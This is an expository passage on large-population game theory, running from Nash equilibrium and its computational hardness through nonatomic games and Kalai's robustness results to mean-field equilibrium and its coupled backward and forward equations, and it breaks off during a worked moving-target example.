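# Large-population games and mean-field equilibrium

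## Nash equilibrium and why it becomes unmanageable with many players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its textbook examples have two or three participants, but many situations people want to analyse have thousands or millions, such as drivers choosing routes through a city, households deciding when to charge a car, or traders in a market. Mean-field game theory is the branch that deals with populations of this size. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions founded it in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently reached much the same idea at about the same time. Because ordinary game theory scales very badly with the number of players, mean-field theory studies one typical player facing the population as a whole instead of following every player.

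### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing actions. In a game where all players move once, at the same time, a strategy may be a single action (a pure strategy) or a set of probabilities for picking among the actions (a mixed strategy). With mixed strategies, players compare expected payoffs.

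A player's best response is an optimal strategy given what all the others do. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy that is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing only their own. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, illustrate the definition with the prisoner's dilemma. The police arrest Ted and Jack for a crime they committed together and question them separately. Each can confess or stay silent. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, and Ted's is listed first.

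| | Jack confesses | Jack stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ted confesses | −3, −3 | 0, −5 |
| Ted stays silent | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Whatever Jack does, Ted is better off confessing, and the same is true for Jack. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to confess and serve six years in total, although they would have served only two if both had stayed silent. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice, but the outcome need not be good for the group.

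Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from this kind of stability by the most that any single player could gain by deviating. Let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff when the players use the strategies σ, and let uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) be the payoff when player i switches to τ and the others keep their strategies. Exploitability is the largest value of uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) over all players i and all strategies τ. When both prisoners confess, exploitability is 0. When both stay silent, it is 1, since either could go free instead of serving a year. When Ted confesses and Jack does not, it is 2, since Ted cannot gain by switching but Jack could cut his sentence from five years to three.

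In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Mutual silence is thus a 1-Nash equilibrium. Whether 1 is large depends on the range of payoffs, which here is five years. Theorists usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale mutual silence has an ε of 0.2. A small ε means that no player has much reason to deviate, but the strategies can still be completely different from those of an exact equilibrium, as they are here. This matters for large populations because mean-field methods usually produce an ε-Nash equilibrium.

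A game may also have several equilibria. Suppose both prisoners serve three years if they make the same choice and five if they do not. Then mutual confession and mutual silence are both equilibria. They are also in equilibrium if each chooses by tossing a fair coin, because either action then leads to four years on average.

### Decisions that unfold over time

In most large-population problems, players make decisions repeatedly. A car owner decides every hour whether to charge, and the battery level in the evening depends on what the owner did in the afternoon. The standard model of a single decision-maker facing repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a list of states (battery levels) and a list of actions (charge or wait). One rule gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and another gives the reward for each state and action, such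 as the value of the stored energy minus its price. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Researchers usually call a strategy in this setting a policy. It prescribes an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state and time. The decision-maker wants the policy with the highest expected total reward.

One finds that policy by working backwards. In the last period the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward, which fixes how much each state is worth at that point. One period earlier, the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state:

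Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ rₜ(s, a) + E Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation. With ten charge levels, two actions and 24 hours, a computer has 480 combinations to evaluate, which takes no noticeable time.

With several such decision-makers, the problem becomes a game again. Guo and Laurière point out that if the policies of all the others stay fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy solves the process created by the others' policies. But the states of this process now include every other player's state, since the price of electricity at six o'clock depends on how many other batteries are empty.

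### How the description grows

If thirty players each choose once between two actions, there are 2^30 possible combinations of actions, a little over a billion. Just describing the game, before looking for an equilibrium, requires listing each player's payoff for each combination, which takes 30 × 2^30, or about 32 billion, numbers.

Two assumptions, anonymity and homogeneity, shrink the list. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, writes that the standard theory rests on both. Anonymity means that a player's payoff depends on how many others are in each state or take each action, not on who they are. Homogeneity means that all players have the same possible actions, dynamics and payoff function. Homogeneous players can still be in different states. For example, one battery may be full and another empty, provided the same rules apply to both.

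A game can satisfy either anonymity or homogeneity without the other. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, gives the example of commuters who care only about how many others take each road but value their travel time differently. This game is anonymous but not homogeneous. With thirty commuters and two roads, each commuter's payoff table has one entry for each combination of their own road and the number of others on the first road, from 0 to 29. That is 60 entries per commuter and 1,800 in all. If the commuters are also homogeneous, they can all share one table of 60 entries.

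| Players (two actions each) | General game | Anonymous | Anonymous and homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 200 | 20 |
| 30 | about 32 billion | 1,800 | 60 |
| 100 | about 10^32 | 20,000 | 200 |

Symmetry makes one-shot games with few actions easy to describe, but it helps much less with games that unfold over time. A hundred players with ten possible states each have 10^100 joint states. If the players are anonymous and homogeneous, it is enough to know how many are in each state, but there are still "109 choose 9", or about 4.3 trillion, ways to distribute 100 players over ten states. A player who also distinguishes their own state from those of the other 99 has some 39 trillion situations to plan for. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take over 300 terabytes of memory per time step, just to compute a single best response. With 1,000 players, the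 number of distributions rises to about 3 × 10^21. People who train learning programs on such problems call this the "curse of many agents". *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) uses it to motivate mean-field methods.

### Why finding an equilibrium is hard even with two players

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but his proof doesn't provide an efficient way to find one. Nobody knows a fast general method even for two-player games, whose payoff tables are of manageable size.

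Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed"), a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for one particular combinatorial reason. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class largely with this problem in mind. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

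The model problem of the class, End-of-Line, illustrates that reason. In a directed graph where every node has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, there can only be separate paths, loops and isolated nodes. We are given a node with an outgoing arrow and no incoming one, which is the start of a path. That path has to stop somewhere, so another endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. The graph may have 2^n nodes, where n is the length of a node's name, which is too many to list. It is described only by two small circuits, one that computes the next node and one that computes the previous node. Following the path will eventually lead to its end, but may take exponentially many steps.

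PPAD consists of the search problems that can be translated efficiently into End-of-Line. A PPAD problem is complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in the mid-2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. They allowed an exponentially small error because equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Others soon extended the result to three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then extended it to two. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that the earlier results had left the two-player case open. The core of the argument, described in Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*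 (2018), is the construction of a two-player game in which every equilibrium simulates, gate by gate, the circuits of an End-of-Line problem. The problem remains hard even when the allowed error ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

All this is strong evidence of difficulty, but not proof, because nobody has shown that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms. Sharper results assume a stronger conjecture, that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of a related conjecture about logical formulas, the exponential time hypothesis, according to the *Computational Complexity* blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The End-of-Line conjecture has not been refuted so far. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the conjecture's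 wording already allows for savings as large as those in the refutation.

Tolerating a larger ε gives only limited help. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best guarantee that Deng and colleagues cite for a polynomial-time algorithm in two-player games is an ε of about 0.31, almost a third of the payoff range. Known guarantees get worse as players are added, approaching an ε of 1, which any strategies satisfy. Assuming the End-of-Line conjecture, Deng and colleagues prove that no fixed ε below 1 is attainable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players, even in symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable. So anonymity and homogeneity alone do not remove the hardness. However, the hard games in that proof have a fixed number of players and ever longer lists of actions, while large-population games tend to have many players and few actions.

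For anonymous games with a fixed number of actions, Liu describes algorithms that find an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed ε, even when every player has a different payoff table. They work because two populations with nearly the same distribution of action counts give a player nearly the same expected payoff. But under the End-of-Line conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of 1/n for n players with three actions, and at exponentially small error the problem is PPAD-complete with only two actions.

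### What averaging does

If coarse accuracy is enough, a large population helps. Suppose each of N players independently takes some action with probability p. By the law of large numbers, the fraction who take it settles near p as N grows. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), which for p = ½ is 5 percentage points among 100 players, 0.5 among 10,000, and 0.05 among a million. The random part of a population average shrinks like 1/√N. Each player's influence on the fraction is smaller still, because changing one player's action moves it by only 1/N.

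A player in a large population can therefore treat the distribution of the others as a forecast. Guo and Laurière give the example of a pedestrian who anticipates where a crowd will be and plans a route around the congestion, assuming that one person's route will not change the crowd's movement. This assumption is not strictly true, but the error is tiny in a huge crowd. Applied to the hundred batteries, it replaces 39 trillion situations with ten charge levels and a forecast that varies by the hour, so finding the best response again takes 480 evaluations. The remaining problem is to find a forecast that comes true when everyone acts on it, which is the idea behind a mean-field equilibrium.

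The averaging argument relies on both structural assumptions. Without anonymity, the population average would leave out things a player cares about, such as what one particular neighbour is doing. Homogeneity allows one typical player's problem to stand in for everyone's. The argument also requires the players' randomness to be largely independent, because a heatwave that reaches every household at once does not average out. Finally, payoffs must change gradually with the distribution. Liu stresses that anonymity does not ensure this, because in an anonymous game one extra commuter may tip a road over a threshold and change everyone's payoff sharply, however many commuters there are.

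The term "mean field" comes from physics. A magnet contains an enormous number of interacting atoms, and tracking every pair is impractical. A mean-field model replaces the separate forces on each atom with a single average force, and requires that average to be consistent with how the atoms behave under it. Laurière traces the game-theoretic term to this tradition, and in particular to "propagation of chaos", the tendency of any few particles in a large interacting system to become nearly independent of one another as the system grows. In games, the mean field is the distribution of states, or of states and actions, across the whole population. Players, unlike atoms, plan ahead. A driver chooses a route based on the traffic expected in half an hour, so the model has to predict the population's future correctly as well as describe its present.

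Yardim and colleagues show that when payoffs and dynamics vary gradually, using the mean-field solution in the real N-player game over a fixed number of time steps leaves an exploitability of order 1/√N, with a constant that can be very large. They also prove that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete in general. The approximation therefore avoids the explosion in complexity as the number of players grows, but it needs further assumptions before it is easy to compute.

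## One-shot games in which no single player matters

In the simplest large-population games, everyone chooses once, at the same time. Nothing changes over time, so equilibrium requires only that every action in use be a best response to the distribution of actions across the population. Traffic researchers and economists worked with versions of this condition decades before mean-field games were named.

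### Wardrop's condition for traffic

To predict the effect of a new road, planners need to know how many drivers will use it. In the early 1950s they usually assumed a speed for each road and sent every vehicle along the quickest route. Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), objected that speed depends on flow, so moving vehicles to the quickest route changes which route is quickest. He looked instead for a division of traffic in which all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. Traffic should tend to settle into this division, because no driver could then save time by changing route. Researchers now call it a Wardrop equilibrium. It need not minimise the average journey time, which Wardrop treated as a separate criterion.

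For parallel routes between two places, Wardrop also showed how to compute the equilibrium. Suppose route i takes bᵢ/(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) minutes when qᵢ vehicles an hour join it, where bᵢ is the time in minutes before they join and pᵢ is the flow at which the formula gives an infinite delay. If the common journey time is t, the routes in use are those with bᵢ below t, and each carries pᵢ(1 − bᵢ/t) vehicles an hour. The equilibrium t is the one at which these flows add up to the total demand. For example, suppose two routes have b₁ = 10, b₂ = 15 and p = 1,000 for both. If demand is at most about 333 vehicles an hour, everyone uses the first route, since it takes no more than 15 minutes. If demand is 1,000 vehicles an hour, 600 use the first and 400 the second, and both routes take 25 minutes.

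The same reasoning applies to a simpler example in which wireless devices each use channel A or channel B. If a share x of them uses A, the delay is 2x on A and 1 + (1 − x) on B. If all the devices used A, the delay would be 2 on A and 1 on B, so a device would gain by switching to B. If they all used B, a device would gain by switching to A. No device gains by switching when the delays are equal, so 2x = 2 − x, which gives x = 2/3 and a delay of 4/3 on both channels.

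A hundred devices cannot split exactly two to one. Suppose 66 use A and 34 use B, with delays of 1.32 and 1.34. Channel A is faster, but a device that moved from B to A would raise A's delay to 1.34 and gain nothing. This split is a Nash equilibrium, although it narrowly fails Wardrop's condition. The condition is exact only if each device is too small to affect the channel it joins.

### Aumann's continuum of traders

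Economists make the same assumption about prices. In a competitive equilibrium, all traders take prices as given and buy the best bundle of goods they can afford, and supply matches demand. Taking prices as given makes little sense if one trader's offers can move them. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) pointed out that with finitely many traders, an individual's influence may be small but is never exactly zero. He therefore represented the traders by all the points between 0 and 1 and replaced sums over traders with integrals. Changing a function at one point does not change its integral, so a single trader has no influence, but a group that fills an interval has some.

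Aumann conceded that a continuum of traders "may seem outlandish", but argued that it is no stranger than treating a fluid as continuous, since a fluid also consists of finitely many particles.

Aumann also used the continuum to prove a theorem that does not hold for any finite number of traders. An allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. Every competitive equilibrium leads to an allocation in the core, but in a finite market the core usually contains other allocations too. With a continuum of traders, the core consists of exactly the competitive equilibrium allocations. Aumann noted that some traders, such as General Motors, are not anonymous, and that a market with such traders calls for a mixed model, in which a few participants are individually significant and the rest form a continuum.

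### Schmeidler's nonatomic games

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players. The idea came from a traffic problem. In an appendix to Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2019), *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, Schmeidler recalls working a side job as a doctoral student in the late 1960s, on a team that advised on transport, mainly around Tel Aviv. The transport experts knew how to optimise, but almost none had heard of noncooperative equilibria. Schmeidler needed a fourth paper to complete the thesis, and wrote up the commuters' problem as a game.

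In a nonatomic game, no single player has positive weight. The players are the points between 0 and 1, and the length of a set of players is its share of the population. Players choose from a finite list of actions, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and on what the population does. Payoff functions may differ from player to player. A strategy profile gives every player a pure or mixed strategy. It is an equilibrium if almost every player is using a best response, meaning that the exceptions have a total length of zero.

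Schmeidler proved that an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies, if payoffs vary continuously with the strategy profile and differ across players in a regular enough way to be integrated. He also proved that an equilibrium exists in pure strategies if payoffs also depend on the other players only through averages, such as the share of the population taking each action.

The two-channel game shows why pure strategies are then enough. Suppose every device picks A with probability 2/3. If instead the devices numbered from 0 to 2/3 use A for certain and the others use B, the shares and delays are unchanged, so both channels are still equally good. More generally, players randomise only among actions that are equally good for them, and a continuum can be divided in any proportion. A fixed division of the same players can therefore replace the randomising, and no player's best response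 changes as long as the averages stay the same.

Without the restriction to averages, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Schmeidler gave a counterexample, which Glycopantis (2014) examines in detail in *Nash Equilibria in Large Games*. The players stand in a line from 0 to 1 and each chooses +1 or −1. A player's payoff is the distance between their choice and the running total (the integral) of the choices of everyone earlier in the line, so the best choice is the sign opposite to that total. Suppose the total is positive at some point, and go back to the last place where it was zero. Everyone in between faces a positive total and chooses −1, but then the total would have fallen below zero. By the same argument it cannot be negative, so it must be zero everywhere. No assignment of +1s and −1s over a continuum can achieve that. If every player instead tosses a fair coin, the total is zero and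 both choices are equally good, so this is an equilibrium. Glycopantis shows that finite versions of the game do have pure equilibria, for instance with players alternating between +1 and −1. As the number of players grows, the alternation becomes finer and does not converge to an integrable function.

Lloyd Shapley raised a more basic objection in the early 1970s. Integrating over players requires the strategy profile to be measurable, and a measurable function is nearly continuous. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain, players who are close together on the line therefore tend to choose similar actions, even though they are supposed to decide independently and their position has no meaning. These researchers propose assigning a size to every set of players, however irregular. This requires a weaker notion of size, under which an exact equilibrium may not exist. But if payoffs are continuous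 to the same degree for all players, an ε-Nash equilibrium still exists for every positive ε.

In applications, the continuum matters mainly as an approximation. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) proves two results for homogeneous players whose costs vary smoothly with the distribution. If everyone in an N-player game uses the continuum's equilibrium as a mixed strategy, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough. Conversely, if symmetric equilibria of the N-player games approach a limit as N grows, that limit is an equilibrium of the continuum game. In the two-channel game, the approximation happens to be exact for any number of devices, because if all the others pick A with probability 2/3, the remaining device has the same expected delay on either channel.

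### Would anyone switch after seeing the outcome?

Actual delays can differ even when expected delays are equal. If N devices each pick A with probability 2/3, the share x on A has a standard deviation of √(2/(9N)). The gap between the two delays is 2x − (2 − x) = 3x − 2, so its standard deviation is three times as large, or about 1.41/√N. That is 0.14 for 100 devices and 0.014 for 10,000.

If 72 out of 100 devices happen to pick A, the delays are 1.44 on A and 1.28 on the other channel, and a device on A could cut its delay by 0.15 by moving. With 100 devices, the probability that some device could gain more than 0.1 by switching is about 40%. It falls to about 2% with 1,000 devices and roughly one in a trillion with 10,000. Most devices on the slower channel could still gain by switching, but too little to matter much.

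Kalai (2004) proved in *Large Robust Games* that this is typical of large games. Game theorists normally have to specify who moves when and what each player knows at that point. These details are often unknown in real life, and small changes in them can overturn an equilibrium. Kalai showed it follows from his first result that, in many large games, the equilibria of the simultaneous game remain equilibria under nearly all such changes. Players may move one after another, see some or all of the earlier choices, talk, make commitments or revise their decisions several times.

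In the 2002 draft of *Large Robust Games*, Kalai gives an example in which people choose between computers I and M. Each person is equally likely to prefer either one and knows only their own preference. A player earns 0.1 for choosing their preferred computer, plus 0.9 times the proportion of others who make the same choice. If all choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pick their favourite. This is no longer an equilibrium when two players choose in turn. If the first picks the computer the second likes less, the second gets 0.9 by matching and only 0.1 by picking their favourite. With a thousand players, a player would do better with the computer they like less only if more than about 56% of the others chose it, and the chance of such an uneven split is under one in a thousand. Early movers see a few choices, but their payoff depends mostly on the many people still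 to come.

Kalai's theorem has four assumptions:

- The possible types (what players privately know about themselves) and actions come from fixed finite lists.
- Payoffs depend on a player's own type and action and on the distribution of types and actions among the others. Kalai calls this semi-anonymity.
- Types are independent across players.
- Payoffs are continuous in the distribution, to the same degree for all players and all population sizes. For every ε there must be a single δ such that two distributions less than δ apart never give payoffs more than ε apart.

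Then for any ε there are constants A and B, with B below 1, that give the following bound for all equilibria of all such games with m or more players. If players in any altered version of the game choose as in the original equilibrium and never revise, the probability that any of them ever reaches a point where they could gain more than ε by deviating is at most ABᵐ, which shrinks exponentially as m grows.

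The proof has two steps. First, a law of large numbers shows that once everything is revealed, it is very unlikely that any player could gain much by switching. Second, if large gains are unlikely with full information, large expected gains are also unlikely with partial information. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player at some point in the game expects to gain more than ε + ζ by switching, then the probability at that point that the player would regret the choice by more than ε with full information must exceed ζ. If the overall probability of such regret is ρ, the probability of reaching such a point is at most ρ/ζ.

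Kalai's result concerns Nash equilibrium, in which players take the others' strategies as fixed, and it does not rule out that a deviation could set off a chain of reactions. In another example from the draft, a million women choose between computers M and I, and then a million men do. Everyone wants to match the others, but the women would rather match on M and the men on I. Reasoning backwards from the last mover leads to everyone choosing M. Yet everyone choosing I is also a Nash equilibrium, and the first woman to deviate from it gains only if more than a million others follow her, whereas in a game with one woman and one man she would need only one follower.

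### Where robustness fails

Continuity is the most demanding of these assumptions. Suppose 10,001 voters each earn 1 for voting with the winning side and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium, since the others are equally likely to lean either way. But after the count, everyone on the losing side could have gained 1 by voting differently. If the count was 5,001 to 5,000, a single ballot decided the result and everyone's payoff. Adding voters does not remove this problem, because the payoff still jumps when a side's share of the vote crosses one half. If officials published a running count, late voters would join the leading side, and tossing a coin would no longer be an equilibrium. Everyone voting yes remains a robust equilibrium, which fits Kalai's observation that continuity matters only near the play expected in equilibrium.

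Kalai's counterexample has one expert, who is equally likely to prefer either computer, and a crowd whose only aim is to match the expert's choice. If everyone moves at once, the crowd can do no better than guess. If the expert moves first and in public, everyone else copies the expert. The expert's influence on payoffs does not vanish as the crowd grows, even though the expert's share of the population goes to zero.

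*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) reviews later work that measures such influence directly, as the most that one player's action can change another player's payoff. In the two-channel game this is 2/N. Low influence matters more than anonymity. For example, people who care only about their neighbours in a social network are not playing an anonymous game, but the equilibria are still stable in hindsight if everyone has many neighbours. Low influence also protects against players who behave erratically. If 100 of 10,000 devices malfunction and always use A, the expected share on A rises from 66.7% to 67%, and A becomes only 0.01 slower than B.

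The independence assumption is harder to drop. Gradwohl and Kalai describe a population deciding whether to go out on the evening of a television programme. On average, two thirds of them know whether the programme is good and stay at home if it is. The others do not know, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the population does. The informed people all make the same choice, so the streets are either crowded or empty, and in at least one case the uninformed regret their choice, however large the population is.

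### Aggregative and evolutionary games

Aggregative games are easy to confuse with nonatomic games. In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as their total. The number of players is usually finite, and they take their own effect on the aggregate into account. The standard example is firms choosing how much to produce. If production costs nothing and the price is 100 minus total output, each of N firms produces 100/(N + 1) in equilibrium, and the price is also 100/(N + 1). With two firms the price is about 33, because each firm limits its output to keep the price up, and with 99 firms it is 1. Firms that ignored their own influence on the price would expand until it fell to zero.

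The two-channel game with 100 devices is aggregative, and the split of 66 to 34 is stable only because a device that moves slows down the channel it joins. Ignoring a single player's effect on the aggregate is usually harmless, but it can change the set of equilibria. Suppose every player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. With N players, switching from 0 to 1 always raises a player's own payoff by 1/N, so everyone chooses 1. In a continuum of players, nobody affects the average, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone chooses 0 and gets a payoff of 0.

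Evolutionary population games may have the same payoffs as nonatomic games, but the players follow an adjustment rule instead of solving for a best response to a correct forecast. They may imitate others who do better or occasionally try another action. *Large-scale games in large-scale systems* (Tembine, 2011) describes an equilibrium of a population game as a state in which every action in use has the highest payoff given the population's distribution across actions, which is again Wardrop's condition. The evolutionary approach also studies whether a population that starts away from equilibrium will reach it.

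Whether the population reaches equilibrium depends on the rule devices use to switch channels. Suppose devices occasionally copy one another, and are more likely to do so the more delay it saves. A standard model is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x), where x is the share of devices on A and 2 − 3x is the delay on B minus the delay on A. From any mixed starting point, x moves steadily towards 2/3. If every device starts on B, however, there is no device on A to copy, and the population stays on B although A is faster. If all devices switch at once to whichever channel was faster in the last round, they jump from A to B and back forever.

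## Mean-field equilibrium in games that unfold over time

Players in a one-shot game have to forecast a single distribution, but when the game unfolds over time, they have to forecast how the distribution will change from one period to the next, which depends on what they all decide. An equilibrium then consists of a strategy and a forecast of the population's whole future, where the strategy is optimal given the forecast and the forecast is correct if everyone follows the strategy.

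### Optimality and consistency

Suppose time runs in steps from 0 to T. The mean field at time t, written νₜ, gives the share of the population that is in each state and takes each action. A representative player in state s who takes action a receives a reward rₜ(s, a, νₜ) and moves to state s′ with probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ). Let J(π; ν) be the expected total reward of one player who uses policy π while the population follows the sequence ν = (ν₀, …, ν_T). Guo and Laurière define a mean-field equilibrium as a pair (π, ν) that meets two conditions:

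- **Optimality:** no other policy π′ gives a higher J(π′; ν).
- **Consistency:** ν is the mean field that results when everyone uses π.

To check optimality, one holds ν fixed and solves an ordinary Markov decision process, working backwards with the Bellman equation. To check consistency, one works forwards. The initial shares μ₀(s) of the population in each state are known, and the later ones follow from

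μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a.

The optimality condition compares policies while holding ν fixed because a single player is assumed to have no influence on the population. If ν changed with π, the condition would compare policies adopted by everyone at once. That is a planner's problem, called mean-field control, and it generally has a different solution.

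The policies in this definition depend only on the time and the player's own state. Players gain nothing by observing the population's distribution, because the randomness of individual players averages out in an infinite population. Anyone who knows the initial distribution and the common policy can calculate every later distribution in advance. This is no longer true when random shocks affect all players at once.

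A small version of an epidemic model that Guo and Laurière describe, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how the two conditions interact. The game lasts three weeks, and half the population is infected in week 1. Each week of infection lowers a person's payoff by 1, and an infected person recovers by the following week with probability ½. In weeks 1 and 2, a healthy person can either stay at home, which lowers their payoff by 0.3 but prevents infection, or go out. Someone who goes out is infected the next week with probability 0.8 times the share of the population currently infected.

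Suppose people forecast that everyone will go out. The infected share in week 2 would then be 45%: the 25% who have not recovered and the 20% who have just caught the disease. Going out in week 2 would carry a 36% risk of a week's illness, which is worse than the loss of 0.3 from staying at home. Going out in week 1 is worse still, with a 40% risk of an illness that brings an average loss of 1.5. The best response is therefore to stay at home in both weeks. But if everyone does that, the infected share in week 2 is only 25%, and the risk of illness from going out that week falls to 20%. Now the best plan is to stay at home in week 1 and go out in week 2. If everyone follows this plan, the infected share in week 2 is again 25%, as forecast. The plan and the infected shares it produces (50%, 25% and 27.5%) form a mean-field equilibrium.

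Each round of the calculation took a mean field, found a best response to it, and computed the mean field that this response produces. A mean-field equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, meaning a mean field with a best response that produces the same mean field. Repeating the process found the fixed point here, but in other games it can continue forever without converging, so researchers have developed more careful algorithms.

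Guo and Laurière prove that with finitely many states, actions and periods, at least one mean-field equilibrium exists as long as rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the mean field. Because best responses can jump, they use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps that can have a whole set of values at one point. In the epidemic, the best choice in week 2 switches from going out to staying at home when the infected share passes 37.5%. At exactly 37.5% the two choices are equally good, so any mixture of them is also a best response, and these mixtures connect the two sides of the jump. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium.

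### Continuous time: one equation runs backward, the other forward

Much of the theory uses continuous time, in which two differential equations replace the backward and forward calculations. It usually also speaks of costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. In a simple version, a player's state is a number x, such as a position or an inventory, which follows

dx = a dt + σ dW.

The player chooses the speed a. The second term is random noise. W is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and over a short time h the noise has variance σ²h. Each player has a separate, independent W. The player wants to minimise the expected value of

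∫₀ᵀ [ a²/2 + f(x, mₜ) ] dt + g(x_T, m_T),

where mₜ is the density of the population's states at time t. Moving fast is expensive, f is a running cost that may depend on where the others are (congestion, for example), and g is a final cost.

Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player in state x. Over a short time h, the Bellman equation is

u(t, x) = minₐ { [a²/2 + f(x, mₜ)] h + E u(t + h, x + ah + noise) }.

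For small h, the expected value on the right is about u + h [∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x + (σ²/2) ∂²u/∂x²]. The second derivative appears because noise raises the expected cost where u curves upwards and lowers it where u curves downwards. After cancelling u and dividing by h, what remains to minimise is a²/2 + a ∂u/∂x, so the best speed is a = −∂u/∂x. Players move in the direction in which their future cost falls, and they move faster where it falls more steeply. Substituting this speed gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

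−∂u/∂t = f(x, mₜ) − ½(∂u/∂x)² + (σ²/2) ∂²u/∂x², with u(T, x) = g(x, m_T).

The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost shrinks as time passes. The right side contains the running cost, the net saving from steering, and the effect of noise. The equation runs backward in time because a player knows the final value of u.

If all players steer this way, the population's density follows the Fokker–Planck equation:

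∂m/∂t = ∂/∂x (m ∂u/∂x) + (σ²/2) ∂²m/∂x², with m(0, x) = m₀(x).

The first term on the right describes how players steer. Players at x move with velocity −∂u/∂x, and the density rises wherever more arrive than leave. The second term spreads the population out, as heat spreads along a metal bar. The equation runs forward in time from the known initial distribution m₀.

Cardaliaguet derives the two equations for more general costs and dynamics. The derivation starts with two distributions of the population, the one players anticipate when they plan and the one their plans produce. The equations become a mean-field game only when the two distributions are set equal, which is again the consistency condition.

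Each equation is standard, but solving them together is hard. At time 0 we know the population but not u, which contains the players' plans. At time T we know only how the final cost depends on the population, not what the population will be. So we don't know enough at either time to start calculating step by step. Guessing u at time 0 and running both equations forward doesn't help much, because the noise term smooths u when the first equation runs backward but magnifies even the smallest error when it runs forward. Laurière calls this forward-backward coupling a key difficulty at the core of mean-field games.

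Cardaliaguet proves that a solution exists by following the same steps as in discrete time. For any anticipated path of the distribution, the first equation has exactly one solution. This step is much easier with the quadratic cost of speed used here, because exp(−u/σ²) then satisfies a linear equation. The second equation then gives the actual path. If the costs are bounded and vary smoothly enough with the distribution, the actual path changes continuously with the anticipated one, and Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some anticipated path is the same as the actual path it produces.

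### The moving-target game

Few mean-field games have solutions that fit on a page. One that does is the moving-target game, a special case of a linear-quadratic model that Laurière presents. A player's state follows dx = a dt + σ dW, as before. The cost is the expected value of

∫₀ᵀ a²/2 dt + (c/2)(x_T − s·m)²,

where m is now just a number, the population's average final state. Each player wants to finish near the target s·m without moving too fast. The constant c measures how much missing the target matters. If s = ½, for instance, everyone wants to end up at half the average, but the average depends on where everyone ends up.

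We first find the best response to a given m. Write y = s·m for the target and try a value function of the form

u(t, x) = ½ p(t)(x − y)² + q(t).

There is no running cost f, so the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation becomes −½p′(x − y)² − q′ = −½p²(x − y)² + ½σ²p. Matching the terms on each side gives p′ = p² and q′ = −½σ²p. The final cost requires p(T) = c and q(T) = 0. The solution is

p(t) = c / (1 + c(T − t)), q(t) = (σ²/2) ln(1 + c(T − t)).

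The best speed is a = −∂u/∂x = p(t)(y − x). A player always moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and the factor p(t) increases as the end approaches.

Since the noise is zero on average, a player's expected distance from the target shrinks at the rate p(t). Over the whole game it shrinks by a factor of 1 + cT, so

E[x_T] = y + (x₀ − y)/(1 + cT) = (x₀ + cT·s·m)/(1 + cT).

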